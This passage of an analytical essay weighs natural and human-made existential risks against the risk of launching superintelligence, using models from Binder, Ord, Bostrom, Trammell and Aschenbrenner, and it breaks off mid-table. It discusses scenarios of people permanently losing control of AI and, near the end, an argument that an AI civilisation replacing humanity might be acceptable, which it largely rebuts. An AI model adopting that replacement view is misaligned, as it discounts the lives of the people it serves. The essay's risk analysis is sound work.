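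If waiting makes AI more dangerous, f is negative, and that alone justifies speeding up AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* describes two ways this could happen. Computing hardware might become so cheap during the wait that many small teams could build superintelligence, including some that can't afford any safety staff. Or a war between great powers might end cooperation on safety. Bostrom adds several more, for example that a pause might push the work into secret or military projects, or might come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when it would help more.

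Natural risk adds almost nothing to these arguments. In the earlier example of a careful developer and a careless rival, the careful developer's one-year wait raised the overall risk by about 0.4 percentage points. At one in a million, the natural risk for that year adds another 0.00009 percentage points, about one four-thousandth as much. A government persuaded by the danger of a careless rival already has a good reason to hurry, and natural risk barely strengthens it.

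### The longest delay that natural risk allows

Natural risk does set a limit on delay. Instead of looking for the best moment, suppose that a delay of a given length would lower the launch risk from 10% to 9%, and ask how long it could last before natural risk used up the gain. Launching now gives a 90% chance of survival. Launching after t years gives e^(−δt) × 91%. The two are equal when

t = ln(0.91/0.90)/δ

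At one in a million, this is about 11,000 years. At 1 in 14,000 it is about 155 years.

| Delay lowers AI risk from 10% to | Longest worthwhile delay at 1 in 1,000,000 | At 1 in 87,000 | At 1 in 14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 1,100 years | 97 years | 16 years |
| 9% | 11,000 years | 960 years | 155 years |
| 5% | 54,000 years | 4,700 years | 760 years |
| 0% | 105,000 years | 9,200 years | 1,500 years |

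The bottom row shows the longest delay that Binder's model could justify, however quickly or slowly safety improves, because delay can't remove more than the whole 10%.

At the hazard rate that fits Ord's estimate, none of these limits affects any delay that people are seriously discussing. At 1 in 14,000, they get close to delays that people might plan. For example, a 20-year pause that lowered AI risk only from 10% to 9.9% would do more harm than good. So it matters somewhat whether modern civilisation has become as fragile as Baum fears, but only for long delays that barely reduce AI risk.

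*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* claims that humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without much added risk from dangers that accumulate over time. This is fair for natural dangers, since a risk of one in a million per year adds up to 0.1% over 1,000 years. But that doesn't mean the wait would be worthwhile. In the essay's model, the alignment problem is solved after 50 years, so the other 950 would add natural risk without any benefit.

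A permanent delay would do far more harm. Bostrom worries that a short pause could become a permanent ban. People might postpone the launch each time the date arrives. Or the people in charge might always be healthy and not very old, with good reason to wait a few more decades, and their successors might be in the same position. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this. The danger is greater if a single developer or an international body controls the decision.

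In Binder's model, a permanent ban is as bad as extinction, because a natural catastrophe eventually kills everyone. If a one-year pause lowered the launch risk from 10% to 9% but had a 1% chance of becoming permanent, that chance would add back about 0.9 of a percentage point of risk and cancel nearly all of the gain. This is the strongest argument against delay based on natural catastrophes, and it gives them thousands of times more weight than the yearly hazard does.

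However, the ban would do damage on the scale of extinction only if it held for hundreds of thousands of years or left humanity unable ever to build superintelligence. Suppose it lasted 1,000 years, longer than almost any government or treaty in history, and people then built superintelligence. At one in a million per year, the extra natural risk would be 0.1%, so a 1% chance of such a ban would add only about 0.001 of a percentage point. Bostrom's swimmer explains how a pause might last for decades, but hardly how it could outlast every change of government and opinion for longer than our species has existed.

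### If AI never becomes completely safe

In the calculations so far, the launch risk keeps falling towards zero. But some of it might come from things that research can't remove, such as the chance that the people who control superintelligence misuse it. Suppose the risk starts at 10% and can never go below 2%, while the part above 2% shrinks by 10% a year. At a natural hazard of one in a million a year, the best wait is 90 years, close to the 92 years without a floor. The launch risk after that wait is just over 2%, about as much as 20,000 years of natural risk.

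In Bostrom's model, AI safety improves at a moderate pace until a system is ready to launch. Studying the real system then brings very rapid progress for some weeks or months, and fast progress for perhaps another year. After several slower years, only fundamental research is left, and he expects progress to become very slow but not stop. He often recommends a pause of a few months or years once the system is ready. He limits the pause because of ordinary deaths among people alive now, which are vastly more frequent than deaths from natural catastrophes.

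Natural risk alone would justify ending the wait only if progress in reducing launch risk had become very slow. If the launch risk were near 2%, reducing it by even 0.01% of its value per year would remove a risk of two in a million, which outweighs a natural hazard of one in a million.

Binder finds that once progress really stops, launching is the best choice in the model even if it is almost certain to end in disaster, as long as the natural hazard never fades towards zero. Without superintelligence, the chance of lasting survival is zero, so even a 1% chance is better. This is the same reasoning as in premise 1. It follows from counting only survival without end, which gives a civilisation that flourishes for a million years before an asteroid destroys it the same score as one that dies tomorrow.

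Counting expected years of survival gives a different answer. At one in a million per year, humanity without superintelligence would last a million years on average, if nature were the only danger. Suppose superintelligence would remove 90% of the natural hazard. A good launch would then bring an average of 10 million years. If the launch risk were stuck at 95%, launching would give only a 5% chance of those 10 million years, or half a million on average, and humanity would do better never to launch. The general condition for launching at all is

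p < 1 − δ₁/δ

where δ₁ is the hazard that remains after a good launch. Bostrom uses a condition of this form for the life expectancy of individuals. The formula for the best moment changes too, to p* = (δ − δ₁)/(δ + λ). If superintelligence removes 90% of the natural hazard, p* is a tenth lower and the best wait is about a year longer. If it removes only a tenth of the hazard, perhaps because telescopes and food reserves have already dealt with most of what can be prevented, the best wait is 23 years longer.

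Binder assumes that a good launch makes humanity permanently safe, even from dangers that aren't natural. As Harris explains in *Summary*, the philosopher David Thorstad found that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower. Protection from one danger is worth more to people who are likely to survive the others. Suppose that other dangers carried a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year whatever happened with AI. Humanity would then last about 1,000 years on average, and removing a natural hazard of one in a million per year would add only one year. A launch risk of 0.1% would cancel that benefit.

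## Human-made dangers as a stronger reason for speed

In Damon Binder's example, the hazard is 0.1% per year. That is too high for natural dangers, but it is close to what Toby Ord's figures imply for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers. The case that humanity faces serious danger until superintelligence arrives is much stronger if it is based on those dangers instead of asteroids.

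In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at about 1 in 30, more than 300 times his figure for all natural risks together. He also gave 1 in 30 to human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen, and 1 in 50 to a group of other human-made dangers. The table shows the result of spreading each figure evenly over the century and putting it into Binder's formula for the launch risk at the best moment, p* = δ/(δ + λ). As before, the launch risk starts at 10% and falls by 10% a year. The table omits Ord's 1 in 10 for AI because the launch risk already covers it.

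| Danger | Ord's figure per century | Hazard per year | p* | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 92 years |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 69 years |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 69 years |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 69 years |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.2% | 39 years |
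| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 1 in 3,000 | 0.3% | 34 years |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 | 1 in 3,000 | 0.3% | 34 years |
| All the human-made dangers above | about 9% | 1 in 1,100 | 0.9% | 24 years |

Even in the last row, the best wait under the formula is 24 years, which would cut the total risk from 10% to about 3%. But the answer now depends heavily on λ, the rate at which waiting makes AI safer. If λ were 1% per year instead of 10%, the best wait would be 18 years and would lower the total risk only from 10% to 9.8%. Launching at once would be best if λ were below about 0.8% per year, whereas with natural risk alone λ would have to be below about 0.001% per year.

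McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* reaches a similar view and finds that other dangerous future technologies are the strongest reason to speed up AI. If the calculation uses Ord's human-made dangers instead of the natural ones, a year's delay removes only about 11 times as much risk as it adds, down from 10,000 times. Delay still reduces total risk, but an error of a factor of 11 in the guess about safety progress would be enough to reverse that.

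People who are less worried about AI could favour haste without believing anything extreme. The superforecasters' median forecasts for extinction by 2100 were 1% from all causes and 0.38% from AI. Medians don't subtract exactly, but this leaves roughly 0.6% for everything else, or about 1 in 13,000 per year. With a launch risk of 0.38%, launching at once is the better choice under the formula if λ is below about 2%, which is well inside the range suggested by the Forecasting Research Institute's scenarios.

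These calculations assume that superintelligence would remove the other dangers and that AI has no part in causing them. Both assumptions are doubtful. Michael Nielsen fears that AI will help people make pandemic viruses, and speeding up AI would also give them that ability sooner. Some of the unforeseen dangers may be inventions that only superintelligence could make. Also, if superintelligence is coming soon anyway, speeding it up by a year removes an early year of exposure, when engineered viruses may be less dangerous than they will be later in the century.

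### A model from 2015

The charitable funder Open Philanthropy quantified this tradeoff in *Differential Technological Development* (2015). The title is Nick Bostrom's term for choosing which technologies to speed up or slow down based on how they affect risk. The model's probabilities come from a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. The median participant gave a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from AI.

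That leaves 14 points for everything else, or about 0.16 of a point per year if the risk is spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100. If safe AI ends the other risks, having it a year sooner removes about 0.16 of a point of risk, so speeding it up by a year is worthwhile unless doing so raises the AI risk from 5% to more than about 5.16%. Having it five years sooner would remove about 0.82 of a point.

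The model doesn't estimate how much acceleration would raise the AI risk, but Open Philanthropy gives an example. Suppose 20 more years of safety research would halve the risk, from 5% to 2.5%. Each year of research removes 0.125 percentage points, less than the 0.16 that a year of other dangers adds, so faster AI lowers the total risk. If the same research took 15 years, each year would remove 0.167 percentage points, and faster AI would raise the total risk very slightly. Nobody knows whether halving the risk would take 15 years or 20, so Open Philanthropy's conclusion that the net effect "seems unclear" is fair.

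The case for speeding up AI also depends on how large the other dangers are compared with AI. In the survey, the other risks were almost three times as large as the AI risk, and speeding up AI by a year was worthwhile if it raised the AI risk by less than 3.3% of its value. Ord thinks AI is more dangerous than all the other human-made risks together, and on his figures the limit is about 0.9%.

Open Philanthropy had little confidence in the survey and guessed that its participants were unusually worried. It also pointed out that the order in which technologies arrive matters. If AI were to arrive in 2050 and a dangerous form of nanotechnology in 2060, AI would already be there in time, so speeding it up would do nothing about that danger. AI might also protect people better against some weapons than others. It might make biological weapons much less dangerous, for example, while nuclear weapons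 could still do enormous damage.

### Moving faster along a fixed path

So far the other dangers have had a constant hazard, but new technology can raise or lower it. The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, study the effect of speeding up technology as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a model in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A:

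δ(t) = δ(A(t))

A world with nuclear weapons but no good way to prevent their use might have a high hazard, while a more advanced world with fast vaccines and reliable treaties might have a lower one. Technology passes through every level in order, and we can choose only how quickly it does so.

Cumulative risk, X, is the area under the curve that plots the hazard against time, and the probability of surviving forever is e^(−X). If the hazard were 0.1% per year for 100 years and zero afterwards, X would be 0.1 and the chance of survival about 90%. The same area is also a sum over levels of technology, in which each level contributes its hazard multiplied by the time spent there:

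X = ∫ δ(A) × (1 / speed at A) dA

Doubling the speed halves the time at each level, so it halves the area.

Suppose technology has to pass through three stages of 20 years each. The yearly hazard is 0.1% in the first stage, 0.5% in the second and 0.1% in the third, and after that the world is safe. The total hazard, X, is then 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.14, which gives an 87% chance of survival. If each stage takes 10 years instead, X is 0.07 and the chance of survival is 93%.

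In the first 20 years, people on the faster path would face a risk of about 6%, compared with 2% on the slower path, because they would reach the dangerous middle stage sooner, though they would also leave it sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that growth can therefore seem to endanger humanity in the short run while making its long-run survival more likely.

Acceleration helps only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero fast enough to keep X finite. If it doesn't, a catastrophe is eventually certain, and a temporary acceleration makes no difference. A permanent acceleration might help by making the hazard fall fast enough.

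*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum post about an earlier version of the paper, objects that speeding up may not be worthwhile if the peak in risk is very high, as it might be with AI. But if humanity will cross the peak anyway and can't lower it, a higher peak makes a quick crossing more valuable. The objection is a good one if going slowly gives people time to lower the peak. The post suggests they could do so by spending a larger share of their resources on safety without giving up growth.

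### Why standing still is dangerous

If technology stopped for good at a level where the hazard was above zero, the area under the hazard curve would grow without limit, so a catastrophe would eventually be certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but people would have to repeat the past century's nuclear standoffs and polluting industrialisation. If such shocks kept happening, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

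Premise 1 also applies to human-made dangers, which are a larger hazard. At Ord's combined rate for these dangers, about 1 in 1,100 per year, the chance of catastrophe reaches 63% after 1,100 years, compared with a million years for natural risk. Permanent stagnation would therefore be a serious danger on the timescale of past civilisations. A ten-year pause would add about a 0.9% chance of catastrophe. The essay *Safe Stasis Fallacy* agrees that the risk would continue if technology were frozen, but stresses that standing still isn't always more dangerous than moving on. People have to compare the two risks in each case.

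The 2024 version of the paper leaves out the possibility that technology could reduce natural risk, and notes that including it would only strengthen the main results. It would, but not by much, because the paper's simulation uses a human-made hazard of about 0.1% per year today, 870 times the upper limit of 1 in 870,000 per year for natural risk.

### How wealth could bring the risk down

The basic model gives no reason to expect the hazard ever to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner look for one in the choices of a society that can give up some consumption to be safer. They write consumption as C = A × x, where A is now the most that people could consume and x is the share they keep. The rest goes on safety, for instance on detecting pandemics, or is lost because the government bans risky ways of producing things. The hazard is

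δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ sets the overall scale, and α and β measure how strongly the hazard responds to technology and to the share consumed. In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling A then doubles the hazard if x stays the same. But people could also keep their consumption unchanged by halving x, which on its own would cut the hazard to a quarter. The combined effect would be to halve the hazard without making anybody poorer.

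Whether people choose to do this depends on how rich they are. A poor society gains a lot from extra consumption and values its future less, so it adopts dangerous technologies as they arrive. In a rich society, extra consumption adds little to people's welfare and they have more to lose, so they give up more of it for safety. As a society gets richer, the hazard therefore rises and then falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed one for inequality. They have found a similar pattern for some kinds of pollution.

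In the model, humanity can survive forever only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer. The number γ measures how quickly it falls. If γ is 1, doubling people's consumption halves the value of extra consumption, and the hazard then falls too slowly for lasting survival. The simulation uses 1.5, a central estimate from economics, at which doubling consumption cuts that value by almost two thirds.

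With technology growing by 2% a year, the hazard in the simulation peaks about 25 years from now and eventually falls by about 0.4% a year. The probability of survival from today onwards is about 65%. Jumping ahead ten years would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points, or 0.07 points per year of acceleration. If AI has a launch risk of 10% and λ is 1%, a year's delay lowers the AI risk by about 0.1 points. So a modest safety benefit from delaying AI would be about as large as the paper's estimated benefit from speeding up everything.

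Acceleration also has an indirect effect on safety spending. If people expect faster growth, the future is worth more to them, which gives them a reason to spend more even before the growth arrives.

Aschenbrenner's first version of the model, from 2020, made risk depend on consumption. According to Harris, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that technology is a more plausible source of the worst dangers. The later version makes risk depend directly on technology, and its authors believe this answers his objection.

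The model also assumes that governments balance consumption and safety correctly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think real policy is far from this, and that serious and lasting policy failures could reverse the result. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies the rise and fall in risk to an economy where humans are still in charge, and adds that a failure to coordinate could prevent the fall. If people had lost control to a superintelligent AI system, their greater willingness to pay for safety might not help them.

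In the paper's model, growth makes people safer largely because it leads them to adopt strict regulation of dangerous technologies sooner, so the paper isn't an argument against regulating AI.

### When safety does not speed up too

Acceleration reliably lowers risk in the basic model only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample. Suppose technology makes the world more dangerous, while safety improves with the calendar however fast technology moves. The hazard is A × x, where x = (1 + t)^(−2) now stands for safety measures that work better each year. If technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k, the hazard is

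δ(t) = (1 + t)^(k−2)

When k is 0.5, the hazard is (1 + t)^(−1.5), and the total area under the curve is 1/(1 − k) = 2. When technology grows faster, with k = 1.5, the hazard is (1 + t)^(−0.5), and the area grows without limit.

| Time t | Hazard, k = 0.5 | Cumulative risk, k = 0.5 | Hazard, k = 1.5 | Cumulative risk, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
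| 99 | 0.001 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 18 |
| 9,999 | 0.000001 | 1.98 | 0.01 | 198 |
| No limit | 0 | 2 | 0 | infinite |

The starting hazard is unrealistically high, but only the shape of the curves matters. The hazard falls towards zero in both cases. With slow technology it falls fast enough to leave a survival chance of e^(−2), or about 14%, but with fast technology it falls so slowly that a catastrophe is certain. Safety measures improve on the same schedule in both cases, but fast technology reaches dangerous levels before they are good enough.

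Speeding up AI alone could have the same effect. Faster AI may not much shorten the time it takes to pass a law, negotiate a treaty or test a vaccine. If superintelligence came ten years sooner but laws, treaties and vaccines came only two years sooner, this would not be the balanced acceleration that the basic model describes.

*AI acceleration*, a pro-speed essay in the newsletter Faster, please!, misses this when it applies the paper to AI. It argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of 20 shortens the exposure to risk. That works if each step includes its share of the safety work and the safety work also goes four times as fast. If developers advance AI's abilities but leave some of the safety work for later, they reach the end less prepared.

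AI also speeds up safety research. AI systems can already write code and run experiments for alignment researchers, and better ones might design vaccines or find faults in other AI systems. But this supports the case for speed only if safety research speeds up about as much as everything else. Suppose superintelligence is 20 years away, and making it safe would take 20 years of research at today's pace. If AI development doubles in speed and safety research goes only one and a half times as fast, superintelligence will arrive in 10 years, when researchers have done only 15 of the 20 years' worth of work needed.

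*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this uncertainty using a company that divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safe. The model covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk that people permanently lose control of AI. All the figures in the scenario are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements.

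In Gan's scenario, a year's delay can greatly lower the risk or raise it. If safety research achieves nothing, limiting AI research so that the process takes 30 months raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with each dangerous system. This is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for speed, applied to AI alone. But if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the company could spend the first year entirely on safety and then develop AI on the original timetable, putting all its spare computing power into safety as it goes. This also takes 30 months and lowers the risk from 75% to 2%, though customers get no service until the end.

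Gan mentions Dario Amodei's argument that today's AI models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If Amodei is right, the reply that AI helps safety work is partly correct, but delay also becomes more useful, because each extra month of safety research achieves more once AI is a good research assistant. That could justify moving quickly until such systems exist and slowly afterwards.

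### When the speed itself is dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also model transition risk, with a yearly hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves how long it lasts, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ−1).

If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the total risk. Each new technology is like one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, which is equally dangerous however quickly the pulls come. The economist Charles Jones's models of AI risk work this way. If ζ is 1.5, doubling the speed raises the total risk by about 41%, which could happen if developers made more mistakes when rushed. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed lowers the total risk by about 29%.

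Acceleration can lower risk even at a higher ζ if a society balances safety and consumption well, because such a society spends more on safety when several dangerous developments happen at once. Once it has begun to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values in the simulation. This result depends on safety measures that cover many dangers at no extra cost. Monitoring sewage for new viruses, for example, protects against viruses from every laboratory at once, but each laboratory still needs its own safety equipment.

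In the current version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that the growth rate of technology that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth can bring both more consumption and less risk. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the best growth rate may be finite when faster experimentation raises transition risk. It is still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

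Even if the best speed is positive, it may be slower than today's. Suppose at the present speed the state risk is 4%, the transition risk is 1%, and ζ is 2. Doubling the speed halves the state risk to 2% and doubles the transition risk to 2%, so the total falls from 5% to 4%, the lowest that any speed can achieve. If the state risk were 1% and the transition risk 4%, halving the speed would be best. People who think superintelligence is a greater danger than pandemics and nuclear war can therefore accept the paper's claim and still want AI to slow down.

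### Speeding up the safer technologies

Differential technological development can reduce the human-made dangers without hurrying superintelligence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering viruses may lower the risk from pandemics more than changing the overall speed of research. On Ord's figures, having superintelligence ten years sooner would cut the risk from engineered pandemics by about 0.3 percentage points. Halving that risk for the whole century, through better vaccines, masks and checks on synthetic DNA orders, would cut it by about 1.7 points.

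Safe research can be hard to separate from dangerous research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that inventions could hardly be separated from the science beneath them and that banning technology went against the whole spirit of the industrial age. The paper still suggests that several years of differential development could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near. Governments could gain from it without separating all research perfectly. For example, a stockpile of good masks would protect people from an engineered virus but would be of little use to anyone trying to make the virus.

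## How much weight the distant future should get

An asteroid large enough to end humanity is very unlikely to arrive in the lifetime of anyone now alive. People who cite asteroids as a reason to speed up AI must therefore care about people who would live thousands or millions of years from now. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad introduces the question with a comparison that the philosopher Derek Parfit made in 1984 between a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was far worse than the step from peace to 99%, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild, while the second war would prevent all later generations from existing.

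### What a year of delay wastes

If later generations count fully, delay in settling space looks very harmful. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) observed that stars are already burning energy that could support people. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10^13 stars, and supposed that 10 billion people could live around each, or 10^23 people at a time. If each lived for about a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. If the stars instead powered computers that simulated human minds, each second would lose about 10^29.

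Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. His reason was that extinction would prevent settlement permanently, while delay would only postpone it. He wrote that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

The figure follows from the lifespan of galaxies, which is billions of years. Suppose that a settled universe would produce value at a steady rate for T years, up to a fixed end. A delay of D years loses D/T of the total. One more percentage point of survival adds 1% of the total in expectation. The two are equal when

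D = 0.01 × T

If T is one billion years, D is 10 million years. If T is five billion, D is 50 million.

This comparison isn't a reason to wait that long, because it leaves out the natural risk that builds up during the delay. That risk matters much more than the waste. A year's delay wastes a billionth of a billion-year future, but it also exposes that future to a one-in-a-million chance of complete loss. A reference entry also called *Astronomical waste* notes that people often use Bostrom's phrase for what extinction would destroy, and suggests calling that "astronomical stakes" instead.

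Delay also puts some galaxies permanently out of reach, because the expansion of space carries them away. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal sent today at the speed of light could eventually reach anything now within 16.5 billion light years. Relative to the galaxies, the radius of that sphere shrinks by about one light year per year, which puts about three more galaxies outside it each year. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the same boundary at a redshift (a measure of how much expansion has stretched a galaxy's light) of about 1.8, so most galaxies in the deepest telescope images are already beyond it.

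Three galaxies a year is only about 1 part in 5.5 billion of the sphere. Ord's limits depend on the expansion of space continuing to accelerate, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. He calls this well supported but not settled.

The table compares these losses with the AI risk that a year's delay might avoid. It assumes a launch risk of 10% and safety progress of 1% per year, which is near the low end of the range considered earlier.

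| Effect of one year's delay | Share of the future lost or gained |
|---|---|
| Galaxies that move out of reach | 1 in 5.5 billion lost |
| Time wasted, if the future would last a billion years | 1 in 1 billion lost |
| Natural risk at one in a million per year | 1 in 1 million lost |
| AI risk avoided | 1 in 1,000 gained |

### Reaching a better future sooner

Bostrom's calculation treats faster progress as a way to start settling space earlier. Faster progress might also make life better in every later year. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Ord finds that whether this idea holds depends on how humanity ends.

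Suppose humanity has five years left, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units, and a sixth year would be worth 6. If people bring all progress forward by a year and the end date stays the same, their five years are worth 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the total rises from 15 to 20. If the end also comes a year earlier, they get only 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the total falls from 15 to 14, because they have skipped the first year without gaining a better one at the end.

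Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, gives the general result. If v₀ is the value of a year now, v₁ is the value of a year at the end, and people advance progress by d years, the gain is about

(v₁ − v₀) × d

with a fixed end date, and −v₀ × d if the end date moves forward too. Neither expression contains the length of humanity's future. The benefit of a better chance of survival does grow with that length, so the longer the future could be, the less an advance is worth by comparison. For a species that would otherwise last a million years, Ord finds that a one-year advance is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near future. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve.

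Ord lists asteroids and supervolcanoes among the things that could end humanity at a time that doesn't depend on how fast we progress. If a dangerous invention ends humanity instead, faster progress makes that happen sooner. Someone who expects a natural catastrophe to end humanity can therefore count faster progress as a benefit, but someone who expects AI to do it can't.

Ord also considers whether progress could lengthen the future by bringing forward technologies that protect people from natural hazards (premise 3). He finds the idea intriguing but doubts it works, because "there isn't actually much natural extinction risk for progress to reduce", while progress seems to be adding larger human-made risks. He compares advancing progress by a year with a year's protection from a one-in-a-million hazard. In a million-year future, each is worth about a millionth of the future's total value.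 In a billion-year future, the advance is worth only about a billionth, while the protection is still worth a millionth.

### The same future on both sides

A vast future doesn't favor haste over caution, because extinction would destroy it whether the cause was a natural catastrophe or AI. Let V be the value of everything humanity would achieve if it survived. A year's delay loses about δ × V through natural risk, where δ is the yearly natural hazard, and gains f × V if it lowers the risk from launching AI by f. Making V a thousand times larger multiplies both amounts by a thousand, so the better choice is still the one that gives humanity the higher chance of survival.

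A large V makes everything else matter less by comparison. Cheaper goods and faster economic growth are worth the same to people alive today whether humanity lasts a thousand years or a billion. Someone who gives the distant future enormous weight will therefore care almost entirely about survival, and should accept a long delay if it makes AI even slightly safer. Bostrom put safety ahead of speed because of the same premise that makes a distant asteroid seem important.

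Humanity would also lose more by going extinct sooner. If a badly designed AI ended humanity in 2035, people would lose the next million years as well as everything an asteroid would have taken from them at the end of that time. So anyone troubled by the distant asteroid should be at least as troubled by an equally likely catastrophe in the next decade.

### Whether a civilisation of AIs would count

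Some people who oppose delaying AI argue that extinction caused by an asteroid would destroy more of the future's value than extinction caused by AI. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation on Earth, while an AI system that displaced humanity might build one whose members had lives worth living. If so, a utilitarian who wants as much wellbeing as possible, whichever species has it, would consider an AI takeover much less bad than an asteroid. On this view, Bostrom's argument justifies great efforts to stop asteroids but not to stop AI from replacing us.

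Bostrom's wording allows for this. In 2003 he described an existential risk as one that would annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. AI systems built on Earth could count as such life. People who call human extinction by AI an existential catastrophe in this sense are assuming that the remaining systems would achieve little of value.

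Suppose that an AI civilisation would achieve a share k of the value that humanity would have achieved. An AI takeover then loses only (1 − k) of the future, and waiting a year is better when, roughly,

f × (1 − k) > δ

With a launch risk of 10%, a rate of safety progress of 1% and a natural hazard of one in a million, waiting is better if k is below 99.9%. Even with a natural hazard of 1 in 14,000, the highest considered here, waiting is better if k is below about 93%. If a civilisation of AIs were half as valuable as ours, the case for caution would be half as strong, but natural risk would still be far too small to outweigh it.

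The conclusion reverses only if the expected value of k is almost exactly 1 or higher. If it is clearly above 1, replacing humanity would be a gain on this view, which would be a reason to hurry even without asteroids. Defenders of the replacement argument don't need to prove that AIs would do better than people, because they can argue that nobody knows. If an AI civilisation is equally likely to be worthless or twice as valuable as ours, the expected k is 1.

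Critics doubt that the uncertainty is so evenly balanced, partly because AIs may not be conscious. If a system feels nothing, a galaxy full of copies of it may contain no wellbeing. Defenders reply that many philosophers think consciousness depends on what a system does, not what it is made of, in which case advanced AIs may well have it. That is a good reason to give AI consciousness a substantial probability, but it doesn't raise k to 1. Someone who is 80% sure that the AIs would be conscious, and thinks conscious AIs would do exactly as well as people, should put k at 0.8, which is far below the 0.999 needed.

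Another objection is that an AI that took control might pursue none of the things people value, such as friendship, knowledge and beauty. Defenders answer that developers train AI systems on human writing, so the systems may pick up much of what people care about. They also doubt that there is a single set of human values to protect. Each generation dies and leaves the world to one that disagrees with it about many things, and few people call that a catastrophe.

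The comparison with generations is weak. Children share their parents' biology, and usually much of their upbringing and culture, so most of what one generation values survives into the next. Parents also choose to have children and hand the world over to them gradually. The comparison is even weaker for the AIs that a launch risk involves. A system that had killed or permanently overpowered eight billion people would have shown that it gave their wellbeing little weight. It might care about the wellbeing of AIs, but that isn't the best guess about a system whose training had gone badly wrong.

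The disagreement is partly about who has the burden of proof. Critics say that calling an AI civilisation about as valuable as a human one is a very strong claim, and that whoever makes it should supply the evidence. Defenders say that preferring humanity without evidence is speciesism, a bias towards one's own species. The defenders are right that the usual case for delay often assumes a low k. But people can be neutral about species without expecting equal results from two very different processes, when they have seen only the human one and know that it has produced worthwhile lives.

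Some people want humanity to continue and don't consider this a reasoning mistake. Defenders of the replacement argument test this preference with a choice between two worlds. In the first, everyone alive gets another hundred wonderful years, then they all die painlessly and sentient aliens take over the Earth. In the second, everyone suffers for two years and dies in pain, and a new set of humans replaces them. Most people would probably choose the first, although it ends the species. This suggests that people care more about living individuals than about humanity in the abstract. But that is little reason to worry less about AI, because a takeover could kill the living individuals too.

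The replacement argument also applies to asteroids. An impact that killed every human would probably leave other animals alive, and the Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years, so another intelligent species might evolve and build its own civilisation. Bostrom also notes that civilisations from elsewhere may already have settled part of the universe before anyone from Earth arrived. If so, natural extinction wouldn't waste everything either. Nobody can say how likely these replacements are, but anyone who allows for successors to humanity after an AI takeover should also allow for them after an asteroid impact.

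### Counting later lives for less

Economists usually give later benefits less weight than earlier ones. Ord accepts this for money, since people can invest money they receive early, and an extra dollar helps a richer person less. Pure time discounting, which gives wellbeing itself less weight merely because it comes later, is more controversial. Its yearly rate is written ρ.

The rate makes an enormous difference to how much risk people should take to abolish a natural hazard. Suppose that humanity produces one unit of value a year for as long as it survives. Without superintelligence, the chance of surviving to year t is e^(−δt) and the discount shrinks the weight of that year by a further e^(−ρt). Adding up every future year gives a total of 1/(δ + ρ). If people launch superintelligence now, they face a launch risk p, and if all goes well the natural hazard is gone for ever. Only the discount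 remains, so the total is (1 − p)/ρ. Launching now is better than never launching when

p < δ/(δ + ρ)

| Discount rate ρ, per year | Greatest acceptable launch risk at δ = 1 in 1,000,000 | At δ = 1 in 14,000 |
|---|---|---|
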